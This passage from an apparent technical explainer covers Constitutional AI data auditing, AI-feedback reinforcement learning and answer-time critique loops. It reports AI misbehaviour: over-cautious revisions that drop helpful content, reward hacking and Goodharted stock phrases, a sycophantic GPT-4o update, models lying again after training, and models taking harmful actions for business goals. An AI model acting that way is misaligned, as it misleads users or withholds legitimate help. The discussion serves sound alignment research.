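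For Constitutional AI, it is natural to group the revisions by principle and round. Sampling eight revisions for each of 16 principles in each of four rounds gives 512, which is enough to measure common faults but can miss rare ones. If a reader checks 500 randomly chosen revisions and finds no example of a fault, up to 0.6 percent of the dataset could still have it (at 95 percent confidence). In a dataset the size of Anthropic's, that is about 4,400 revisions.

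### Six faults to look for

| Fault | What to count | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Critique saved as a revision | Answers that discuss "the assistant's response" | Resample that round and all later ones |
| Reference to a missing draft | Phrases such as "here is a revised response" | Cut the phrase or resample |
| Repeated endings | Repeated word sequences and shared final sentences | Delete the repeats, filter what remains |
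| Drift or over-correction | Later revisions that lose good content without reducing harm | Stop at the earlier round |
| Remaining harm | Revisions that a separate judge model finds harmful | Resample, then filter |
| Lost helpfulness | Reasonable questions that get no useful answer | Stop earlier and add helpful examples |

**Critiques saved as revisions.** If the helpful-only model writes a critique when it should write a revision in the wifi example, the training record pairs the user's question with an explanation of why the assistant's last response was harmful. A model trained on such records may respond to users by criticising a reply that nobody gave. Sampling the revision again from the same context will often fix the problem. Any later rounds also need replacing, because in them the model revised a critique instead of an answer. If the fault is common, improving the worked examples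 is better than repairing records one by one.

**References to a missing draft.** Besides "here is a revised response", Hugging Face found openings like "based on the messages above". A simple rule can delete these. A sentence such as "I shouldn't have recommended that app" is harder to remove cleanly, so resampling is safer. The search must skip apologies for a reply that appears in the prompt, as in the arson example.

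**Repeated endings.** A standard measure of repetition, which Li, Lan and colleagues and Zhang's project both use, is

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

"Have a great day" written three times in a row contains 11 word pairs, of which only four are different, so its rep-2 score is 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. Written once, it scores zero. Three farewells barely change the score of a long answer, so Zhang's project defines a second measure, the share of answers whose last sentence or last four words appear earlier in the same answer.

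Neither measure detects a farewell that appears once in each of 5,000 revisions. A developer can find it by counting how many revisions end with the same sentence. Rules can delete exact repeats and runs of emojis using less compute than a model would, and with less risk of changing the meaning.

Later rounds of revision can drift or over-correct and spoil a good answer, as the fourth round did in the grocery example. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research in which agents damaged correct work across six kinds of task after being told it was faulty. It also cites evidence that longer critiques can contain more invented defects.

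A judge model can measure drift by comparing each revision with the one before it and scoring harm and useful content separately. For each prompt, the developer then keeps the last revision that made the answer safer and discards the rest. If most answers stop improving after the first round, it makes sense to run only one round for the whole dataset. This loses some variety but removes many near-duplicates.

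**Remaining harm.** Hugging Face also generated revisions in a sarcastic style. One answers a question about whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. It mocks the user, but recommends night because fewer people are around, and ends by suggesting that the user find a legal way to make money. A search for disapproving words would count this as a refusal, so a judge model should get the whole revision and the prompt. It should not get the critique, which might bias it toward treating the problem as fixed.

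Filtering can make a large difference even when it removes few examples. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on its own revised solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. The model solved 52.9 percent of puzzles on the first try after training on 6,500 unfiltered revisions, and 63.0 percent after training on 5,900 that had passed a correctness check. A filter for harm will probably help less, because a program can't check for harm as exactly as it can check arithmetic.

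The earlier invented example had 10.4 harmful revisions in every 100. If a judge flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the good ones, filtering would leave 87.2 revisions, of which 2.08 are harmful, so the rate would fall from 10.4 to 2.4 percent. The flagged revisions are likely to cluster in topics that the model handles badly, so deleting them may leave the fewest training examples on the topics where they are most needed. Resampling before deleting avoids some of this loss, and counting the deletions by topic shows where new prompts are needed.

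Revision can make answers less helpful, because red-team collections include questions with acceptable answers. One of Zhang's prompts is a question about who the most effective bank robbers were, and the first draft begins a list with John Dillinger. The critique identifies nothing offensive but faults the question for hinting at admiration for criminals. The revision is harmless, but it opens with a warning about the severity of crime instead of the history.

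Worked examples can spread this fault through a whole dataset. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a user wants ideas for pranking a boss. The draft includes some harmful ones, such as sending fake documents to clients, but the revision offers no pranks. A better example would replace the harmful pranks with harmless ones.

Deleting such revisions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rest of the red-team data still gives the model little practice in ordinary tasks. When Hugging Face mixed its revisions with a large set of general conversations, the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team thought this was probably because a strong chat model had written the revisions, so a weaker model's revisions might not have the same effect. Before training on the full dataset, a developer can fine-tune on a small part of it and test first and second turns separately, since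 an average score would have hidden how much of the Llama model's loss came from follow-up questions.

### Keeping the critiques as records

A developer who deletes the drafts and critiques can still find most of these faults but will have trouble tracing them to a cause. Suppose 3 percent of revisions refuse harmless questions. If the developer finds in the saved records that most of these refusals came from a single principle, they can reword that principle and rerun only the affected examples. Without the records, they can only filter the revisions or start again.

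Each record should include the prompt, principle, round, draft, critique and revision, along with the model version and any later edits. Storage is easy, since all 1.65 million pieces of text that Anthropic's loop produced would take up roughly a gigabyte at about 100 words each. The records contain harmful drafts, so they should be kept apart from the training files, with limited access.

Hugging Face also used the drafts for DPO, with each draft as the rejected answer and its revision as the preferred one. This works only if the revision is better than the draft, which is another reason to check the revisions for remaining harm.

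However, a saved critique doesn't necessarily explain the revision that follows it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 842 revisions that recent models wrote in response to feedback on coding, instruction-following and reasoning tasks. A judge model classified 44 percent as addressing all of the feedback, 34 percent as addressing some of it and 22 percent as addressing none. In one case, a model playing an adviser on side jobs should have declined an off-topic question about AI and painting. Despite feedback pointing this out, the model answered the question in each new attempt and merely recommended a different painting job.

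A revision can also fix the problem for reasons unrelated to the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) notes that a correct revised answer may follow a vague or irrelevant critique. Its method therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. When revisions are meant to reduce harm, a developer could check whether each revision is safe and use Kim and colleagues' score to measure whether it follows its critique or makes unrelated changes. A person should read the records with low scores.

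Even when a critique is relevant and the revision matches it, the critique may not have caused the change. To test a single record, a developer can sample several revisions of the saved draft with the critique in the context and several without it. If both sets make the same change, the critique probably wasn't needed for it.

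## What the reinforcement-learning stage adds

The second stage of Constitutional AI further trains SL-CAI, the model fine-tuned on revisions, using scores for its own answers. This stage has no critiques or revisions. Some runs used written reasoning to decide which answers were better, but Bai and colleagues left that reasoning out of the training data too.

### From two answers to a reward

SL-CAI generates two answers to each red-team prompt. The researchers then put the prompt, both answers and a randomly drawn principle into a multiple-choice question for the feedback model. In the basic version, the feedback model is a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. The researchers therefore put a few worked examples in the same format before the question and end it with "The answer is:", so the next token should be A or B.

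The 16 principles for this stage differ from the 16 used for critique and revision. Each is a single instruction for choosing between answers, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues found that drawing a new principle for each comparison made the preference model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout.

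They recorded how strongly the feedback model favoured each answer, not just which one it favoured. Suppose it gives answer A a log-probability of −1.2 and answer B a log-probability of −0.5. The probabilities are e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30 and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, and the remaining 0.09 belongs to other tokens. Dividing B's probability by the total for A and B gives

label for B = 0.61 / (0.30 + 0.61) ≈ 0.67

This is a soft label. A hard label would be 1 for B and 0 for A, however close the choice was.

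The preference model learns to score answers so that its predicted preferences match the labels. Under the formula for predicted preferences given earlier, a label of p for B corresponds to a score gap of

s_B − s_A = log(p / (1 − p))

For this label, the gap is 0.7, which is also the difference between the two log-probabilities.

The researchers made one such comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a single preference model on the mix, so its score reflects both harmlessness and helpfulness. They then trained SL-CAI by reinforcement learning with that score as the reward, using all the prompts from the supervised stage and 965,442 new ones written by a model.

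### A score instead of an answer to copy

In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate a revision written by another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes an answer y to the prompt x and gets a score R(x, y) for it. In the simplest form of the method, each update moves the parameters in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes y more likely, and b is a typical score. The update makes an answer more likely if it scores above b and less likely if it scores below. Supervised fine-tuning is the same update with the revision in place of y and the first factor fixed at 1. Bai and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm based on the same idea.

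The model therefore imitates a harmful revision in the supervised data as closely as a good one, whereas the second stage makes a harmful answer rarer if the preference model recognises the harm. The second stage also trains the model on text it writes itself. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a weakness of supervised training called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. SL-CAI has had little practice at recovering from a bad first sentence about shoplifting, because few of the revisions begin that way.

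A score carries much less information than a finished answer. If a refusal scores poorly, the score doesn't show whether the problem was a rude opening or a missing suggestion about food banks. Finding out requires scoring many variations.

### Labels from a judge that reasons first

In some runs, the helpful-only model served as the feedback model because it wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. It was prompted to think step by step, so it compared the two answers in a reasoning trace before choosing one. By the end of the trace, the model has usually stated which answer is better, so its final choice is almost determined. A probability of 0.98 for B then mostly reflects that statement and is a poor guide to how likely B is to be better.

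One solution is to sample several traces and average the results. Bai and colleagues tried this with five traces per pair on their test of 438 pairs, and accuracy improved slightly, but doing it for the whole dataset would have required five times as many traces. They instead clamped the labels, moving any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. With a range of 0.40 to 0.60, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.60 and a label of 0.02 becomes 0.40.

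| Label for B | Where it comes from | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard label | No limit |
| 0.98 | Judge with a trace, unclamped | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | The same, clamped to 20–80 percent | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | Soft label from the example above | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | Judge with a trace, clamped to 40–60 percent | 0.4 |

Clamping may have helped because unclamped labels push the preference model towards very large differences in score. Bai and colleagues found that RL-CAI learned to give more extreme answers without clamping. Clamping to 20–80 percent improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further. Without reasoning traces, soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

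Clamping also discards information. If nearly every trace ends in near-certainty, nearly every label becomes 0.40 or 0.60. A choice between shoplifting tips and a refusal then gets the same label as a choice between two polite refusals. The preference model can recover some of the difference from many comparisons, because refusals should beat shoplifting tips almost every time, while a slightly more polite refusal should beat another refusal less consistently.

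Clamping a feedback model's scores can't correct a consistent bias. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Random errors by crowdworkers partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if a feedback model always scores a comforting tone higher, the preference model will learn to do the same, and clamping will only weaken that bias.

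### What happens to the reasoning

The trace never reaches the assistant, because the preference model receives only the prompt, the two answers and the label, and the assistant learns only from the preference model's score.

| | Supervised stage | Reinforcement-learning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Critique of one answer | Trace comparing two answers, in some runs |
| What the reasoning can change | Any part of the revision | The label |
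| What goes into training | Prompt and revision | Prompt, two answers and label |
| What is left out | First draft, critique, principle | Trace, principle |
| What the assistant learns to write | The revision | Its own high-scoring answers |

The second stage preserves much less of the reasoning. In the grocery example, a critique mentioned theft's harmful effects on society, and the next revision warned that theft harms others. In the second stage, the same point in a trace could only count in favour of an answer that already contained the warning, and it would be lost if neither answer did.

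A label that is almost always 0.40 or 0.60 holds about one bit of information, so all 182,831 labels would fit in roughly 23 kilobytes. The pairs of answers contain far more information, but SL-CAI generated them before the feedback model did any reasoning.

The trace would also make a poor training target for the assistant, since it discusses options labelled A and B that no user supplied. As with critiques, a developer can save the traces to find out why the feedback model preferred certain answers.

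### What the first stage does for the second

The supervised stage makes thoughtful refusals common, so the model needs less exploration (trying different answers to find ones that score well) during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues expected this to shorten the reinforcement learning. Suppose, for illustration, that one model refuses thoughtfully once in 1,000 answers and another once in five. Over 1,000 prompts, there would be about one thoughtful refusal to reward from the first model and about 200 from the second.

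SL-CAI also writes the pairs of answers that the feedback model compares. Bai and colleagues suspected that starting reinforcement learning from the same model that wrote the pairs gives better results, because the preference model then learns to judge the kind of answers it will have to score. As training changes the assistant, its answers become less like the ones in the comparisons, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. They suggested collecting new AI comparisons during training to keep the preference model up to date. Doing the same with human feedback had helped in their earlier work.

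The pairs are also more useful when the two answers differ. If SL-CAI gave nearly the same refusal twice, a judge that wrote out its reasoning would still have to pick one, and the clamped label for its pick would be 0.60 even though the choice was nearly arbitrary. Bai and colleagues wanted varied revisions to help exploration, but the variety may also have made these comparisons more informative.

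### How crowdworkers rated the models

To compare the finished models, crowdworkers chose the better of two models' replies at each turn of a conversation. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models saved at different points in training.

The helpful-only model was the most harmful, followed by SL-CAI, then the model trained by human feedback to be both helpful and harmless, and finally RL-CAI. SL-CAI was also less helpful than either of the models trained by human feedback, so fine-tuning on revisions alone did not produce a competitive assistant. The reinforcement-learning stage made the model much more harmless without making it much less helpful. Using reasoning traces for the labels made RL-CAI slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

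The comparison with human feedback was somewhat uneven. The researchers told the crowdworkers judging it to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The preference model for the human-feedback assistant was trained on earlier data, in which workers had probably rewarded evasiveness. That assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the assistant was losing comparisons because it was becoming more evasive. Some of RL-CAI's lead may therefore come from a training objective closer to the new instructions, not from any advantage of AI labels over human ones.

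A separate test measured absolute harm. Crowdworkers had tried to draw harmful content from a model, then rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to score each assistant on 64 prompts, with 256 answers per prompt. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while RL-CAI and the assistant trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful. The researchers warned that the scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers may use the scale differently.

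Neither test isolates the contribution of the supervised stage. The models trained by human feedback started from a pretrained model, while RL-CAI started from SL-CAI. Bai and colleagues did not report a run that used AI labels to train a model that had not first been trained on the revisions.

### Over-training

Too much reinforcement learning made RL-CAI worse. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models could be too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or add stock phrases to most of their answers. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one over-trained model firmly said no, then offered to listen if the user was struggling and ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for." When asked whether white people are superior to other races, a model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

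Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They do not explain where the phrases came from, but the feedback model probably had a slight preference for warm answers in many comparisons. The preference model would then score warm answers slightly higher on any prompt, and reinforcement learning would train the model to add warmth everywhere, including in answers to people who had shown no distress.

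The cause is therefore probably different from the cause of the repeated farewells in the Llama 3-8B replication, which already appeared in the revisions. A developer who notices a stock phrase can search the revisions for it and test SL-CAI for it before reinforcement learning begins. If the phrase is rare in both the revisions and SL-CAI's responses, the reward is the more likely source, and cleaning the revisions won't help.

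Bai and colleagues describe three remedies. They reworded some principles, and three of the 16 now include an instruction for the feedback model to avoid answers that sound, for example, preachy, accusatory or condescending. They also used all 16 principles for labelling, and made the labels soft or clamped. They judged the effects on the answers by reading samples, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

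Over-optimisation has also affected a widely used product. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update three days after release.

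### Whether the supervised stage is still needed

Recent research suggests that the value of each stage depends on what the starting model can already do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that supervised training is essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely produces answers worth rewarding. It also warns that supervised training can make a model generalise less well, while going straight to reinforcement learning risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

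*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports an example of the first problem. Reinforcement learning hardly converged without a supervised stage, because the base model followed instructions so poorly that nearly all its answers got very low scores. The paper notes that other studies reached completely different conclusions. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for and combine information, about half the systems skipped the supervised stage for simplicity. The developers of the rest reported steadier early training and faster learning.

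Many projects now start from a model that someone else has already trained to follow instructions. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used preference training first and supervised training afterwards. A larger model answered prompts with a constitution in its context, the model in training answered without one, and DPO training favoured the larger model's answers. The trained model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself for the supervised stage. This order worked for three small models, but all three were already instruction-tuned, so it may not work for a developer who starts from a pretrained model, as Anthropic did in 2022.

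Supervised safety training also helps some models much more than others. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used the same safety data to fine-tune two models that reason before answering. One became notably safer, while the other's average safety score rose by only 0.02. The paper concludes that supervised training alone is not enough to make such models reliably safe.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning added to a supervised model with eight billion parameters. A judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's when both had the same new principles in context. It preferred the trained model's answers 78.2 percent of the time after supervised training alone and 94.7 percent after reinforcement learning. GPT models served as judges during reinforcement learning. When the original eight-billion-parameter model replaced them,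 the figure was still 89.2 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger judge. The trained models write out their critiques, so these results may not apply to a model like SL-CAI that answers directly.

Preference training does not always add much. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues used data from their critique-and-revision loop to train two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, then tested them without the principles in context. The untrained model's answers averaged 1.68 for following the principles. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 4.60, while preference training with DPO raised it only to 1.70. DPO seems to have barely changed the model, possibly because of the training settings, but in this experiment the revisions were clearly more useful as answers to imitate than as the preferred answers in comparisons. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* also describes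 a finding that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers could beat the full AI-feedback process. In that case, much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model as the judge.

The most direct evidence from Anthropic is in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Before that, one version had received only generic supervised training. The other three had learned from documents about the constitution, and two of those had also trained on high-quality supervised data about harmlessness or the model's values. The models with this extra training kept their advantages through reinforcement learning, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of training strengthened each other. They cautioned that good earlier training does not replace good reinforcement learning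 and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a similar concern. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution that required honesty. The training used documents, then supervised examples, then reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The model's rate of lying on a standard test fell after the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after reinforcement learning, even though the judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution. Developers should therefore test the model after each stage, since a later stage can undo an earlier gain.

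The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same, so learning the constitution first had slowed the damage from the bad reward but not prevented it.

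A good reward can have equally broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations, each graded on written criteria for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computation. The model trained on the conversations did better in 44 of 53 evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Both models had the same earlier training, so the experiment shows what the added conversations contributed but doesn't test whether a supervised stage is necessary.

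Training on critiques may also help prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compared three starting points for a four-billion-parameter agent: the untouched model, a model trained to imitate an expert's solutions, and a model trained on written critiques. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the critique-trained model did about 5 percent better on new tasks than either of the others. The model trained to imitate the expert earned more reward during training than the untouched model, but did no better on new tasks. The suggested explanation is that it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened.

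SL-CAI also starts reinforcement learning after imitating finished answers, and it has already trained on about a quarter of the prompts in that stage. The same problem could therefore affect Constitutional AI, though the evidence comes from one small model doing a different kind of task. A developer could check by comparing the harmlessness of answers to old and new prompts as training continues.

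## Running critique and revision each time the model answers

A developer can also use the loop without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For every request, the model writes a draft, critiques it and revises it, and the user sees only the final version. A user who asks for help hacking the neighbour's wifi gets a refusal like SL-CAI's, but the model may have given the hacking advice in its hidden draft.

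| | Loop used to make training data | Loop run at answer time |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reasons | Before release | During every request |
| Who pays | The developer, once | The developer in computation and the user in waiting time, with every answer |
| What the critique is about | Drafts for the training prompts | The draft for this user's request |
| What record exists | Critiques of another model's drafts | A critique of the draft behind this answer |
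| How to change a principle | Generate new revisions and fine-tune again | Edit the text |

When the model critiques each answer as it responds, the critique can address details that no training prompt contained. If the user explains that the neighbour is away and has asked them to reset the router, the model can consider that in its critique, whereas SL-CAI has to rely on what it learned from other requests. If someone later complains about the answer, the developer can look up the critique, though it may not show the real reason the model revised its answer.

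The two uses also suit different models. The training loop needs a model that writes harmful drafts. At answer time, a developer would normally start with an assistant that answers most requests acceptably and use the loop to correct the rest.

### Nine generations instead of one

Four rounds of critique and revision take nine generations, while SL-CAI needs one. The nine can't run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. If each takes five seconds, the user waits 40 seconds for the first word of the final revision, while SL-CAI can display its answer as it writes.

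Training costs more at the start. Anthropic's loop produced about 1.65 million pieces of text for the supervised stage. Running the loop at answer time adds eight pieces per request, so it reaches the same total after

1,645,479 / 8 ≈ 206,000 requests

Fine-tuning also takes compute, but a popular assistant would soon handle several times 206,000 requests. A hospital's internal tool with 200 requests a day would take almost three years to reach that number.

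The loop can be shorter if the model checks its draft first and writes a critique and revision, in a single generation, only when the draft fails. If a share p of drafts fail, this takes 2 + p generations on average. With one failure in ten, that is 2.1 instead of nine.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues tested an early version of critique and revision at answer time in *Self-Refine* (2023), three months after Anthropic published Constitutional AI. One model writes an answer, then gives feedback on it and rewrites it, up to four times. Examples in the prompt encourage the model to point to a particular phrase and propose a specific change.

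Unlike Anthropic's loop, Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and its feedback in the context, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In the grocery example, this might have prevented the last round from removing the legal warning that the previous round had strengthened. It also makes the context longer with each round.

Critique and revision improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. In a comparison of dialogue replies, GPT-4's refined versions were preferred over its originals 74.6 percent of the time. But in mathematics GPT-4 improved only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models were better at fixing errors than at finding them. None of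 the seven tasks involved harmful requests.

### Reflect

In *Reflect*, published in January 2026, Bell and colleagues adapted the loop to a written constitution. They compared two versions. In both, the model answers with all the principles in its context. The second version also rates the answer, then critiques and revises it if any rating is too low. The difference in results shows what checking and revising add to giving the model the principles alone.

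The evaluation used 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming collections, with 12 principles for one and 10 for the other. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

| Model | 12 principles: prompt only | 12 principles: Reflect | 10 principles: prompt only | 10 principles: Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
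| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in all six comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's average score under the 12 principles rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, but its violations fell by more than half. The loop mostly corrected the minority of answers that were bad, which is useful when a single failure has serious consequences.

However, few of these violations were harmful. Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that the models had not learned in training, such as using gentle humour or including a parallel from non-Western history. When a user asked how to cause psychological harm through online trolling, GPT-4.1-mini declined to give any methods in its first answer. The revision added a note on how certain the answer was and a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives. Another principle called for major events in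 US history, so the revised answer to a parent who wanted help with a child's chores mentioned the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad. The results show that the loop can enforce unusual rules, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it makes answers safer.

The scoring seems reasonable. Bell and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate answers, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about violations 81 to 89 percent of the time, roughly as often as the people agreed with each other. The loop also did little damage to factual accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's score on one general-knowledge test fell from 87.6 to 85.8 percent, but it fell by the same amount when the model had the principles in its prompt and did not revise its answers.

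The next table adds token counts and results for Reflect to the earlier results for Bell and colleagues' adapted version of Self-Refine. The three familiar principles are honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method, using GPT-4.1-mini | Tokens, 12 unusual principles | Violations | Tokens, 3 familiar principles | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
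| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

With the 12 unusual principles, Reflect prevented about half a violation per answer and used roughly 5,800 extra tokens for each violation prevented. With the three familiar ones, the percentages correspond to four violations without Reflect and three with it, out of 1,500 judgements. Even if that difference is real, preventing one violation took about 216,000 tokens. The loop is therefore hard to justify for principles that a model already follows, unless the remaining violations are very harmful.

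### Four rounds without fine-tuning

*Statutory AI*, published in August 2026, provides better evidence about harm. Delage and colleagues compared four random rounds of critique and revision with a single matched round. The four random rounds are Anthropic's loop with no fine-tuning afterwards, so they show what the loop can do at answer time. The earlier table gave GPT-5's verdicts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the answers.

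The four-round loop alone reduced the share of harmful answers by at least 42 percentage points for all three models, as measured by both judges. The judges' ratings differed more on the share of answers that remained harmful. GPT-5 classified 29.5 percent of Mistral's final answers as harmful, and Gemini classified 42.8 percent.

These falls are much larger than most of those in *Reflect*, partly because Delage and colleagues chose prompts that often defeat a model's safety training and took first drafts from models without the principles in their prompts. They did not test a model given only the principles, so some of the improvement might have been possible without critiques or revisions.

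Roughly 20 percent of the requests in the adversarial collection match none of the five themes, so a live service that used the legal articles would also need a fallback for such requests. It could use randomly chosen principles, but four rounds of critique and revision with them took Qwen two and a half minutes per prompt, which is too slow for most conversations.

### Finding mistakes without outside help

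Several studies have found that models improve their answers very little when nobody tells them what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. The models had up to five turns.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew when revising | Passed at first | Passed by the fifth turn |
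|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the checklist | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The items its last answer had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Gemini could make most of the corrections but couldn't identify which ones were needed. When Lee and colleagues revealed half of the items to models, the models addressed those but still struggled with the rest.

A constitution is a little like the whole checklist, because it tells the model what to look for. But the checklists were much more specific, since experts or models wrote them for individual problems, often from a reference answer. A principle about crime has to cover everything from shoplifting to fraud. The test also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes.

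Whether revision helps also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to word games. In the logic puzzles, where a model can easily check a proposed solution, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and turned at most 2.1 percent of answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 percent of its answers and spoiled 13.25 percent, so revising made it slightly worse. Models gained little or nothing on tasks that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films.

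More encouragingly, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction, especially on complex tasks. The gains appeared both with and without outside sources of information, but were steadier with them.

Some failures come from a model's reluctance to question its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The blind spot is

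1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but only 28 percent of its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

A critique request probably has a similar effect to "Wait", since it interrupts the answer and asks the model to look for problems, so the blind spot may be smaller in Constitutional AI than in this experiment. However, Tsui had inserted most of the errors. When models reviewed mistakes they had actually made, this time in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

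### Harm may be easier to recognise

These studies tested reasoning and knowledge, not harm. Finding a slip in a long proof can be as difficult as writing the proof, but a model can recognise that an answer explains how to make a bomb without knowing how to make one. In *SDGO* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-72B identified every harmful request when asked whether it was harmful, but defended against only 21 percent when answering them.

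Asking a model to judge safety before it answers can close much of the gap between its judgements and its actions. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which users gave models harmful material as part of an otherwise harmless task. When the prompt included an explicit safety check, every model gave significantly fewer harmful responses, and the models' actions matched their own safety judgements more than 93 percent of the time. A critique is a longer version of such a check, so prompted self-correction should work better for obvious harms than for mathematics.

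Repeated correction may add little after the early rounds. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a seven-billion-parameter model general instructions to avoid toxic or biased answers. Toxicity levelled off after about six rounds, but performance on social bias and jailbreak resistance peaked after the first round and stayed there. They also inserted immoral instructions in a few of the rounds. The model's internal signs of toxicity rose at once, even after several rounds of good instructions. Critique and revision at answer time may have a similar weakness, because the user's text stays in the context throughout.

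The loop may not prevent at least two kinds of harm. One is harm that the model fails to recognise, as happened with some of the small models whose refusals researchers had removed. The other is harm that the model recognises but accepts. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful actions to achieve a business goal, although they rated the harmfulness of the options similarly to people. In such cases, a critique that identifies the harm would not be enough, and the revision request would also have to make clear that avoiding the harm matters more than the goal. If the model can act through tools, the loop has to finish before the model acts, because a revision cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

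### Choosing between training and answer time

Training makes most sense when the principles rarely change and the model answers many requests. Answer-time revision is more attractive when principles change often or differ between customers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, built a test for the second situation, with separate rules for children's stories, health education, travel planning, programming and biochemistry. Each answer gets the score

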